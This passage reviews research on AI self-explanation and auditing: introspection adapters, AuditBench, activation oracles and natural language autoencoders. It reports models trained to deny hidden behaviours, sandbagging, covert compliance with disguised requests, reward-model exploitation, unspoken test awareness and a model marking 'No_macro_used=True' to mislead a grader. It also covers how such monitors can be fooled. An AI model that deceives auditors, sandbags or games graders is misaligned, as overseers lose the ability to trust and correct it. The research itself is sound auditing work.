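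The training has two stages. The first trains one shared adapter to make each version describe its own behaviour in the first person when asked general questions, such as whether it has any unusual characteristics. The loss is essentially the one Goel and colleagues used. To make the task harder to pass by accident, Shenoy and colleagues removed explicit mentions of some behaviours from the versions' training data and added ordinary conversations.

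An adapter trained this way often produces false reports, so the second stage trains against them. The researchers set aside a tenth of the behaviours during the first stage, then collected the adapter's reports on them and had a language model score each report from 1 to 10. They paired reports that scored at least 7 with reports that scored at least two points lower, and true descriptions with descriptions of unrelated behaviours. Preference training on these pairs improved reports on both familiar and unfamiliar models.

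The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models that some of the same researchers had helped to build. Each model has one of 14 worrying behaviours, such as quietly favouring one country's interests, and has been trained to deny it. An AI agent questions each model, with or without an extra tool, then submits ten guesses and succeeds if any of them is right. With the introspection adapter, the agent succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best tool that looks inside the model. Tools that look inside the model include activation oracles, which are separate models trained to describe activations.

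The six-point lead is modest, and allowing ten guesses is generous. When the researchers questioned the models directly with the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 gave a correct description at least once, which is impressive for models trained to deny their behaviour. However, an auditor also sees the wrong descriptions and doesn't know which ones are correct.

The grading was also lenient about detail. In one example given to the judge, a model withholds information from users who might harm animals. The judge was told to accept a report that the model constantly brings up animal welfare. Such a report would point an auditor to the right subject but not to the withheld information.

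This design partly addresses a worry raised by Marks, one of Shenoy's co-authors, that later training could break a model's ability to report on itself. The reporting mechanism sits in a separate adapter, which the hospital could attach after fine-tuning and remove after the audit, so the hospital would need no explanation data of its own. On AuditBench, the adapter often still got models to report behaviours they had been trained to deny. Those models had not been trained against the adapter itself, which Shenoy and colleagues have released publicly.

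### Tampered refusals, hidden goals and sandbagging

Shenoy and colleagues also tested nine models that had been covertly fine-tuned not to refuse disguised requests but to behave normally otherwise. A second model condensed the adapter's reports into five guesses for each fine-tuned model. At least one guess was right in 57.8% of runs, and seven of the nine models were detected at least once. The reports described compliance without objection but never mentioned that the requests were disguised.

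One successful list shows how loose the standard for success can be. Its first guess was that the model plays down medical emergencies, a claim the adapter often makes up. Its second, that the model follows instructions without questioning them, was correct. Its fourth was that the model refuses some requests and inconsistently allows others. A list that includes both uncritical compliance and selective refusal has a fair chance of being right about many models, so the success rate would be more informative alongside the rate for unmodified models.

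The hardest case was a copy of the model whose hidden goal was to please the automated judges used in its training by exploiting their biases, a goal that Lindsey and colleagues had also studied. Across 100 questions, the model reported two of the 52 known behaviours that serve this goal without the adapter and 16 with it. It had learned one of the 16 by generalising, without being directly taught it. But it never reported that it was trying to please the judges. An auditor would have a list of odd habits and would still need to work out their common cause, which matters most. This may be a limit of the training data and not of the method, because the adapter had only learned to report one behaviour per model.

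Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. The UK AI Security Institute built two sandbagging models for an earlier exercise, in which none of ten detection methods reliably identified such models. With an introspection adapter attached, 33.0% of the two models' answers mentioned some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't sandbag.

The difference is encouraging, but a single report of sandbagging would be weak evidence. If one model in ten were a sandbagger and these rates held, only about 19% of such reports would come from real sandbaggers. An auditor could ask a model many times, but would then need the normal rate for similar models as a comparison. Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless versions of Llama 70B on which to measure that rate. They also warn that the two models might share some incidental feature with the sandbaggers used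 to train the adapter.

The reports also got the details wrong. A typical one was "I will answer current events questions incorrectly unless a password is included", which describes the adapter's training examples rather than the model being examined. One of the two models also had harmless quirks meant to distract investigators, and the adapter often reported those instead.

### Behaviour already present in the original model

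An adapter trained on changes to a model could easily miss problems the model had from the start. To test this, Shenoy and colleagues used two AuditBench models. One always gives Anthropic's researchers positive feedback, and the other cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. Shenoy and colleagues fine-tuned each model into a new set of versions and trained an adapter on them, using labels that never mentioned the original behaviour. They then attached the adapter to the starting model.

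The adapter reported the original behaviour 8% and 10% of the time, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviour was added after the adapter's training, and zero with no adapter. It is somewhat surprising that the adapter reported the original behaviour at all, because the behaviour was present in every version and so never helped to predict a label. However, a developer who wants to audit its main model is in the same position, and false reports are most common in this case. When attached to the original Llama model, the adapter often reported habits from its training examples.

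Larger models report their learned behaviours more accurately, at least for familiar kinds of behaviour. For new behaviours from the training categories, the share of correct reports rose from 37.7% in a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% in one with 14 billion. Without the adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size. Shenoy and colleagues consider model size the most important of their changes. Training on more categories also helped the 14-billion model, which improved from 20.5% with one category to 64.4% with seven. On AuditBench, it improved only from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, and then stopped improving. Variety therefore brought only some of the generality that Goel and colleagues had hoped for.

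The researchers think the adapter brings out knowledge that the model already has. A width-1 adapter in a single layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. In a model trained to add safety warnings to every sentence, words related to hazards and protective gear were detectable in the middle layers even without the adapter, but faded before the output. The adapter kept them active through to the output.

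A model could report a habit this way without knowing it has the habit. A model that adds safety warnings to everything would probably have words about safety active whenever it writes, including when it writes about itself. An adapter could succeed by making the model talk about whatever is unusually active. That would explain why small adapters work. It would also explain why the model with the hidden goal reported individual habits but not the goal, if no single set of words stands for that goal.

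### Side effects in publicly available models

In all of these experiments, somebody implanted the behaviour that the model was supposed to report. The hospital's problem is different, because nobody intended the change. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, studied 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B that people had uploaded to Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The models' purposes range from answering medical questions to talking like a pirate.

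The researchers gave each fine-tuned version 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, had a language model rate the replies from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and compared the averages with those of the original model. Fine-tuning made models riskier on average in many categories but safer on copyright. Versions of the same model differed so much that the average is a poor predictor of any one version's risk, which is a good reason to check each one.

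Judging by their names, some of the versions come from safety research and were meant to change how the model refuses or to make it write insecure code, so not every change was a side effect. Yoshida and colleagues say only that the change need not have been the aim of the fine-tuning.

They trained adapters to report whether a version had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category. They also designed a new kind of adapter. In a fine-tuned layer with input x, the original weights produce Wx and the fine-tuning adds an update d. An ordinary introspection adapter adds a third term, so that the layer's output is

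Wx + d + BAx.

The trained part, BA, sees only x. The "delta-aware" adapter takes the original output and the update as separate inputs, and the layer produces

Wx + B[A₁(Wx), A₂(d)],

with both inputs first rescaled to a standard size. It can therefore learn directly from what fine-tuning changed.

The table shows how often each method got the direction right for fine-tuned models left out of training. The last two columns also use four new categories: financial harm, sexual content, copyright and politics.

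| Method | New models, Qwen | New models, Gemma | New models and categories, Qwen | New models and categories, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always giving the commonest answer in training | 64.6% | 53.7% | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Classifier reading activations | 66.4% | 50.9% | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Ordinary adapter | 71.6% | 52.7% | 47.0% | 43.6% |
| Delta-aware adapter | 72.6% | 60.6% | 56.3% | 51.9% |

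The delta-aware adapter scores best in every column, but only slightly better than a rule that ignores the model. The test included only 12 Qwen models and nine Gemma models. For Qwen with new categories, that makes 48 combinations of model and category, so the adapter's eight-point lead over the rule amounts to about four combinations. For Gemma in the same test, the delta-aware adapter did worse than the ordinary one on a score that gives safer, riskier and unchanged equal weight, 26.3 against 36.7. Its higher accuracy apparently came from favouring the most common answer.

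Some of the labels are fragile too. A version counts as riskier if its average rating rises by 0.08. The politics category has 20 requests, so a single reply moving from 1 to 3 would raise the average by 0.10 and change the label.

When the categories were new but the models were familiar, a simple classifier did better than either adapter, averaged over several measures. Yoshida and colleagues accept that classification alone shows no clear practical advantage for self-reports. They see an advantage in the adapter's ability to also write a report in plain language, which a classifier can't do.

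They tested this with reports of 200 to 300 words. Fine-tuned models with either adapter scored far higher than those without one, and the delta-aware adapter did best overall. However, the models without an adapter had not been shown what a report should look like. Many sentences in the published examples, such as one saying that the model kept a strong refusal boundary for most direct requests, would fit many fine-tuned models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna rated the original replies, wrote the reference reports and judged the results, so anything it tends to miss would affect all three steps.

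### Typical behaviours and outside explainers

An adapter trained on hundreds of implanted behaviours also learns what such behaviours are usually like. It could score fairly well by guessing, especially when the judge accepts any of ten guesses, and some results suggest that it partly does. Its false reports come from its training examples. Adding harmless behaviours to the Llama adapter's training lowered its average rate of correct reports on one group of AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that this biased the adapter against reporting harmful behaviour. Only one of the eight adapters they compared was trained without the harmless examples, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

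Guessing can't explain the most specific reports, such as a habit of mentioning tidal pools. Nor can it explain how Goel and colleagues' adapter nearly always found one hidden topic out of thousands. It could explain broader reports, such as that a model sandbags or has become slightly riskier. For sandbagging, the comparison with other models suggests that almost half of the reports would have appeared anyway. Scoring every report against other models' behaviours as well as the right one would help detect guessing, since a guess would match both about equally well.

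The reports that pass this check meet Li's requirements of accuracy and, for the most part, causality. Whether they show privileged access is still open. The AuditBench comparison tests an adapter trained on hundreds of purpose-built models against existing auditing tools. Unlike the tests by Binder and colleagues, it does not include an outside model that had learned from the same examples and could see the target's replies or activations. Shenoy and colleagues say they do not claim introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense and leave testing for it to later work.

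Yoshida and colleagues' classifier comes closest to such a rival, because it was trained on the same labels and took the fine-tuned model's activations as input. It outperformed both adapters in one of three tests and the ordinary adapter in two.

The design of the delta-aware adapter is also hard to reconcile with introspection. The adapter reads the fine-tuning update d as data and never adds it to the layer's output in the usual way. The model that writes the report is therefore closer to the original model, given a record of what changed, than to the fine-tuned model. When the researchers added the update back in, Qwen's score on new models and categories fell from 32.5 to 26.6 on the measure that weights all five degrees of change equally. The results varied a lot between training runs, so the drop may not be real, but there is no sign that the reporting model needs to have the habit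 to describe it. A hospital could then question a trusted copy of the original model instead of relying on the version it is worried about.

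## Separate models that read activations

A hospital with a trusted copy of the original model could also feed that copy activations recorded from the suspect version. The copy would be a separate explainer, which reads the target's activations and describes them in words. Li calls such tools extrospective. They are the closest alternatives to self-explanation because they also give plain-language answers, and they can be used without retraining the target.

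### Answering questions about activations

SelfIE and Patchscopes insert an activation into the prompt of a model that has not been trained to interpret it. LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, trains the model to interpret the inserted activations. As Barez and colleagues describe it, each training example consists of an activation, a question and an answer. The researchers give the target model an instruction that sets some property of its behaviour, such as talking like a pirate, and record its activations. The explainer model receives these activations and a question, such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and learns to produce the answer. A commercial language model writes the prompts, questions and answers.

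This limits the training data to properties that a prompt can set, and Barez and colleagues doubt how well the skill generalises. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, set out to train an explainer that could answer any question about an activation. The oracle is a copy of the target with a LoRA adapter. Its prompt contains the layer number, a placeholder for each activation and the question. At placeholder i, where the oracle's own activation is hᵢ, they add the target's activation vᵢ, scaled to the same length:

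h′ᵢ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ · vᵢ/‖vᵢ‖.

With untrained models, the size of the inserted vector changed the answer. Scaling the vector prevents this and also lets researchers insert other vectors, such as the difference between two models' activations on the same text.

The oracle learns from about a million examples of three kinds. Some are LatentQA's questions about prompts, and others are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In the rest, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations. These need no labels, so researchers can make as many as they like from any text. Training took 10 GPU-hours on an H100 for Qwen3-8B and 90 GPU-hours on an H200 for Llama-3.3-70B.

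The researchers tested the oracles on models fine-tuned to keep secrets. Twenty versions of Gemma-2-9B had learned to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. Although the oracle was trained only on activations from the original Gemma, it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that uses the model's internals. On versions of Llama that follow hidden instructions, the corresponding scores were 59% and 52%. On one of the three kinds of secret, however, a method that only prompts the target model did better than the oracle.

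An oracle doesn't show which part of the activation led to its answer. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi et al., 2025) addresses this by limiting the information the explainer receives from the target. For each token, an encoder measures the activation along 32,768 directions, called concepts, and passes on only the 16 strongest. A decoder, again a copy of the target with an adapter, answers questions from those concepts alone. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so the question can't influence which concepts it selects.

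Most of the training needs no labels. The researchers cut web text into consecutive pieces of 16 tokens. The target reads two pieces, the encoder reads the target's activations on the second, and the decoder learns to predict the piece that follows. The researchers then train the decoder on questions about what the target assumes about a user, such as whether the user is married.

An auditor can look up the concepts behind the decoder's answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's refusals of harmful requests usually cite the user's safety, but the decoder's answers cited legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label mentioning legal contexts. This is weak support for the liability answers, because the label also covers full stops and references to future events. The question put to the decoder was also leading, because it asked whether the assistant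 was more concerned about the user or itself.

Huang and colleagues also compared the decoder with asking the target model, Llama, directly. They asked Llama for large prime numbers, such as the 9,950th, and included the answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked whether it had used any shortcuts, Llama tended to make up a clever mathematical trick. The decoder revealed the real shortcut far more often than Llama did. The best results came from a version of the decoder with no bottleneck, which lacks the traceability that motivated the design.

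In another test, they injected concepts into the activations for the message "Hi." The decoder named a directly relevant concept much more often than Llama did when asked what it was thinking about. Both tests favour the decoder because it was trained for this kind of task and Llama was not. But they show that activations can contain information that the target doesn't report when asked.

### Turning an activation into text and back

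*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method from Anthropic that needs almost no labels and, unlike oracles and decoders, doesn't need anyone to think of a question. It uses two more copies of the target model. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an estimate of the activation, AR(z). If the estimate is close to h, the description must have carried much of the information in h.

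The two models train together to minimise the reconstruction loss

L = E[‖h − AR(z)‖²],

which is the average squared distance between the real activation and the estimate. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²],

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

A fresh copy of the target can't do the verbaliser's job. It has never met an activation from a middle layer in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. Training therefore has two stages:

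1. **Warm start.** Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and describes what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to produce this description from the target's activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This usually explains 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance.
2. **Reinforcement learning.** The verbaliser writes descriptions of new activations, and the reconstructor turns each one back into an estimate. Training makes the descriptions that led to better estimates more likely. At the same time, it adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error. A KL penalty, similar to the regulariser in the hint experiments, helps to keep the text readable.

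The finished autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 explain 60% to 80% of the variance. At 70%, the squared error is 30% of what always guessing the average would give.

The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even in English. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the scores improved. To check for a private code between the two models, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, translated them into French and shuffled the order of their points. The scores fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely on the text's ordinary meaning.

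During the warm start, however, the verbaliser learns to imitate another model's guesses about what a language model is thinking. The researchers admit that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. A description may therefore sound like a train of thought partly because of this training.

Researchers can test whether a description matters to the target's behaviour by editing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", this time with Opus 4.6. The verbaliser's description of the activation at the line break repeatedly mentioned rabbits. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and had the reconstructor convert both versions into activations. They then added the difference between the two to Opus's activation at the line break. Opus changed its rhyme as intended about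 half the time, though some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edited text contained "mouse", so the edit might simply have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt told Opus that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference, Opus gave odd numbers more often, although the edit did not mention odd numbers. This result supports the claim that the description captured something Opus was using. But the original behaviour depends on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

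### Findings from Anthropic's audits

Anthropic used these autoencoders to examine Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes replied in Russian to prompts written entirely in English. The autoencoders' descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language. They searched the data and found such examples. This is strong evidence that the descriptions are useful, because the faulty examples can be checked without relying on the descriptions.

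In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out the answer before calling the tool. Attribution graphs supported this, since features for "ends with 91" were already active while it read the question.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions showed signs of Claude recognising a test in 16% of transcripts from an evaluation of destructive coding, although Claude never mentioned this in its text. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% on ordinary conversations.

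These percentages are useful for comparing tests, but not for estimating how often Claude thinks it is in one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the transcript if any description mentioned a test, so sampling more tokens would have raised the figures. On a test in which Claude could blackmail an engineer, the method detected awareness less often than Claude openly expressed it.

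Another, simpler explanation for some of the detections is that the verbaliser recognised the benchmark by itself. It is a copy of Claude, which has probably read about SWE-bench, and an activation may contain enough of the problem's text to identify it. Measured awareness tended to fall when the researchers rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, but this also changed the text that the verbaliser could have recognised. In a better check, measured awareness rose when they added a direction for "being tested" to the activations and fell when they subtracted it. The descriptions therefore respond to that direction, but this doesn't settle how many of the 26% came from it.

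The researchers also ran an auditing benchmark on the model that Lindsey and colleagues had studied, a version of Haiku 3.5 that secretly exploits its judges' biases. Its training data included invented documents about an Oxford study that listed these biases. An AI agent had to discover the motive behind the model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. The agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs with an autoencoder but no access to the training data, and in under 3% with other interpretability tools.

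This success rate is still low, but the result is notable because Shenoy and colleagues' introspection adapter reported individual habits of a similar model and never the goal. In successful runs, the agent typically got the model to show a habit and then found a description of it as a known bias of the judges. The result depends on the layer, since autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not the idea that connects them. The autoencoder also gave no benefit when the agent could search the pretraining documents alone, because a search for "reward model" found the invented study almost immediately.

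Training and using these models both take a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips (576 chip-hours), several times the compute used to train the oracle for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. Reading every token of a 10,000-token transcript would require generating about five million tokens of description.

### False descriptions that reconstruct well

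The descriptions often contain falsehoods. For a text about Korean royal records, the verbaliser may name a source that the text never mentions. In the couplet experiment, it quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more often true. They therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and try to confirm those themes by other means.

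They had hoped the reconstructor could help catch errors. On average, the reconstruction was worse after deleting a true claim than after deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. These tests also cover only claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. There is no such record for checking a claim that the model suspects a trick.

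*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests why reconstruction misses errors. It falsified one claim in each description and had a substitute reconstructor pick the matching activation out of 40. The reconstructor succeeded 95.0% of the time with the original descriptions and 94.9% with the falsified ones. Falsifying the claim increased the angle between the estimated and true activations by only 0.06 degrees, while using a different activation's description increased it by 23.86 degrees. If the reconstructors in real autoencoders behave like the substitute, training hardly penalises a false claim about the right activation, though it strongly penalises describing the wrong one.

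*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the same objection on conceptual grounds. Reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, but not that the description is correct. A hospital file with the right name, age and address identifies a patient even if the diagnosis in it is wrong. This objection weakens the case for using the reconstruction score to measure faithfulness, but it doesn't affect the findings that were confirmed independently, such as the faulty training data.

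Researchers disagree about whether more training helps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that in retrained autoencoders, better reconstruction brought more specific information but also more confabulation. It is unclear whether the two have to go together. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested skills that auditors need, such as detecting that a hint misled the model. Every score improved early in training, but some later fell. Developers should therefore not use the reconstruction score alone to decide when to stop training. The paper also reduces false claims by making several changes to the original method, which Mossing also worked on.

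*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) likewise judges faithfulness claim by claim. Each claim must be true of the activation and grounded in it. Auditors need this standard because a mostly accurate description may still be false on the point that matters to them.

### Reading the text instead of the model

The main objection to all these tools is that the explainer may be recovering the prompt from the activations, which researchers call text inversion. Suppose a patient tells the medical model that he probably has reflux, and an oracle reports that the user's suggestion influenced the diagnosis. The oracle may have recovered the patient's words and inferred the influence from them. An auditor could make the same inference from the transcript alone.

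*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compared answers based on activations with answers based on the text alone, using questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country uses. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a LatentQA explainer reading the activations answered 64% correctly, and so did the same Llama model given only the text. For Ministral-8B, the explainer answered 61% correctly and the text-only model 68%.

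They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama. Although the reconstructions were imperfect, Llama equalled or beat the explainer on four of the six kinds of question. The activations therefore contain enough of the text to account for much of the earlier success.

A harder test uses facts that the target has learned and the explainer has not. The researchers invented people, taught a target their biographies, and then gave the target only a name. When a person's country fitted the name, the explainer identified the country 72% of the time, presumably by guessing from the name. When the researchers shuffled the countries among the people, accuracy fell to 3%. With invented names and countries, it was zero.

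They also tried the reverse, pairing an explainer that had learned the invented biographies with a target that had not. The target's activations could not contain these facts, but the explainer still gave them in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of these were probably lucky guesses. An auditor would still have mistaken the explainer's own knowledge for the target's.

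Karvonen, Chua and colleagues ran a version of the shuffled test with their more broadly trained oracles. Accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% for the open-weight models, and reached 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The facts exist only in the target's weights and the oracle had never seen them, so it must have read something besides the text. The secret-word results support the same conclusion, as does *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). It applied autoencoders built for four original models to copies trained to conceal "moon", "ship" or "snow". The descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions, though at positions after one of the copy's own hints, a person might guess the word too.

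So text inversion cannot explain everything, but it remains a problem in ordinary audits, where the prompt usually contains many clues. In Huang and colleagues' test, the secret shortcut was in the user's message, and anyone who read it would suspect that the model had used it. The problem also arises in Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview, where the model used a macro against instructions and then wrote "No_macro_used=True" in its code. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, but a suspicious reader of the code might have concluded the same thing.

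Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to improve the oracles and to test them with fewer such clues. They added training questions about what a model will write next in its chain of thought, choosing ones that would be hard to answer from the text so far but might be answerable from the model's activations. Together with other changes, this raised the average score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero is chance. The oracles also made fewer false claims and gave fewer vague answers.

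Two results show how hard it is to exclude text inversion. When asked why a model was about to abandon its line of reasoning, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The higher score beat the same model reading the full text without oracle training, but 50 activations also contain more text to reconstruct than one does. Another test uses identical tokens from different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ. This shows that the oracle doesn't just repeat the tokens, but it could still be reconstructing the earlier text, which differs between the contexts and leaves traces in the activations.

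Self-explainers face a similar objection, since Li, Guo and colleagues' Qwen explainer predicted patching results almost as well without the patched activation.

### The range from outside to inside

Outside cross-family experiments, nearly all these explainers start as copies of the target model. They differ in how much of the target they keep and in how they get its activations.

| Explainer | Relation to the target | How it gets the activations | Source of training answers |
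|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive concept decoder | Copy with an adapter | Reads 16 concepts per token | Later text, then questions about users |
| Activation oracle | Copy with an adapter | Researchers insert them | Known prompts, labelled texts and neighbouring tokens |
| Natural language autoencoder | Two fine-tuned copies | Researchers insert one at a time | Claude's summaries, then reconstruction |
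| Feature explainer (Li, Guo and colleagues) | Fine-tuned copy | Researchers insert a feature | Existing feature labels |
| Introspection adapter | The fine-tuned model with an adapter | Computes them itself | Behaviours that researchers implanted |

Li presents the feature explainer as a step towards introspection, but it is built much like an activation oracle, so the difference between outside and inside explainers is one of degree. The clearest change is in the last row, where the same model computes the activations and reports on them.

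An explainer model reads a target model's activations much better if it starts as a copy of the target. When Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, it correctly answered between 0% and 20% of the questions in each category, while a copy of Llama correctly answered 41% to 84%. An explainer from another developer would be more independent, but with current training it often can't read the target's activations.

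Training labels are easier to get for outside explainers, because predicting nearby text and reconstructing activations require no experiments on the target model. Self-explanation has mostly relied on patching results, feature labels or implanted behaviours. The two approaches could share their data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest also training future verbalisers to predict the results of patching experiments, one of the tasks Li, Guo and colleagues use.

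A target model that has learned to deny a habit may deny it to an auditor, but a separate explainer that reads the target's activations doesn't depend on what the target says. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that a verbaliser might report honestly even if the target would lie, because its training rewards it for conveying what is in the activation. However, a verbaliser that starts as a copy of a deceptive model may inherit some of its deceptive tendencies, and false claims reduce its reward only slightly.

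A hospital could reduce this risk by using an explainer built from the original model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that autoencoders explain almost as much variance when applied to lightly fine-tuned versions of the model. But such an explainer lacks whatever the target learned later, and the experiments with invented people show how badly it can then perform. Anthropic's autoencoder for the auditing benchmark started from the misaligned model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the invented Oxford study. That probably helped it name the motive but made it somewhat less independent of the target.

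**Ease of use.** A self-explainer that answers ordinary questions is much more convenient than an outside explainer, which needs the target's activations. Customers of most commercial models cannot get these. Anyone can try autoencoders for two open-weight models on the Neuronpedia website. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) says that Neuronpedia's programming interface allows 120 requests an hour, of up to 16 tokens each, so reading a 10,000-token transcript would take more than five hours.

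However, a question can suggest its own answer, as when an auditor asks whether a model took the user for a Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could raise or lower their own oracles' scores by 10%. An autoencoder gets no such cue, but the reader has to find the useful sentence in its long and often muddled description.

**Failure modes.** Oracles tend to answer even when they have little evidence. Sampling several answers and checking whether they agree helps identify unreliable ones. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that agreement among 20 answers was the best-calibrated measure of confidence for free-text replies. On a secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but left only 19.4%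 of cases with an answer. Agreement won't reveal an error that the oracle makes every time, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts.

Retraining the target model can break its ability to explain itself, and can also make a separate explainer outdated. Comparing their explanations would catch some errors. But if both explainers started as copies of the same model, they may make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

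Few experiments compare the two designs directly. Huang and colleagues compared their decoder with a target model that had not been trained to explain itself. Shenoy and colleagues' introspection adapters beat activation oracles on AuditBench, but only the adapters were trained on models with implanted behaviours. Neither comparison shows which design works better when both receive the same training.

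Bauer and colleagues describe the closest thing to a fair comparison in a footnote. They trained a copy of the target model on the oracle's tasks but gave it the preceding text instead of the activations. Because the copy is nearly the same model as the target, it can compute similar activations as it reads, so it is a kind of self-explainer. It performed about as well as the oracle. They ran this control only once, early in the project, and do not treat it as strong evidence. If the result holds up, they say, oracles would be no more useful than text for monitoring, though they could still help to audit a different model or to find out what a particular activation contains.

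A stronger version would train both designs, with equal data and computation, to predict the effects of removing a hint or patching an activation, then test them on new kinds of questions and again after further fine-tuning of the target. For evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that asking Opus 4.6 whether a transcript came from a test might also work. They prefer the autoencoder because a model asked a follow-up question can reconsider the whole transcript and may answer dishonestly. In a smaller experiment, researchers could steer Opus towards or away from "being tested" by known amounts and compare how closely its answers and the verbaliser's descriptions follow the changes.

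## Reliance on reports that nobody can check

When researchers steer Opus by a known amount, they can check whether its answer is right. A hospital that asks a model why it diagnosed reflux usually can't check the answer, and it wouldn't need to ask if it already knew the reason. The value of self-explanation therefore depends on whether a model trained on questions about itself with known answers also answers accurately when nobody knows the answer.

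Some answers are unknown only because finding them is expensive. The hospital could pay researchers to check 50 randomly chosen explanations out of several thousand. If all 50 were right, it could be about 95% confident that fewer than 6% of the explanations were wrong. If it checked 300 and all were right, that limit would fall to 1%. But nobody can check a report about a mechanism that researchers haven't discovered, or about a motive for which no test exists. For these reports, the hospital can only hope that the training carries over.

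### Two policies that fit the same training answers

The best-known account of how transfer could fail predates most work on self-explanation. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People watch the predicted video and approve the sequence if the video looks good. But some sequences would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look good. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the swap or the tampering.

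Christiano and colleagues consider adding a "reporter", which uses the predictor's computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can supply correct answers only for simple cases, for instance when a weak AI system runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. Two very different reporters would give those answers:

- The direct translator takes what the predictor has worked out and puts it into words.
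- The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

The translator and the simulator have the same training loss if the training answers are all correct. Their answers differ only when a theft is too clever for people to notice. In that case, the translator's answer is that the diamond is gone, and the simulator's is that it is safe. If people made mistakes in the training answers, the simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces the mistakes.

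Self-explanation has the same ambiguity, with an interpretability tool in place of the person. An explainer trained on automatic feature labels could learn what features respond to, or what the labelling program would write about them. A medical model trained on the results of deleting users' suggestions could learn to report what influenced it, or only to predict what the deletion test would find. The difference would show up when the test gives the wrong answer, for example because the model reacts to the word "reflux" and not to the suggestion.

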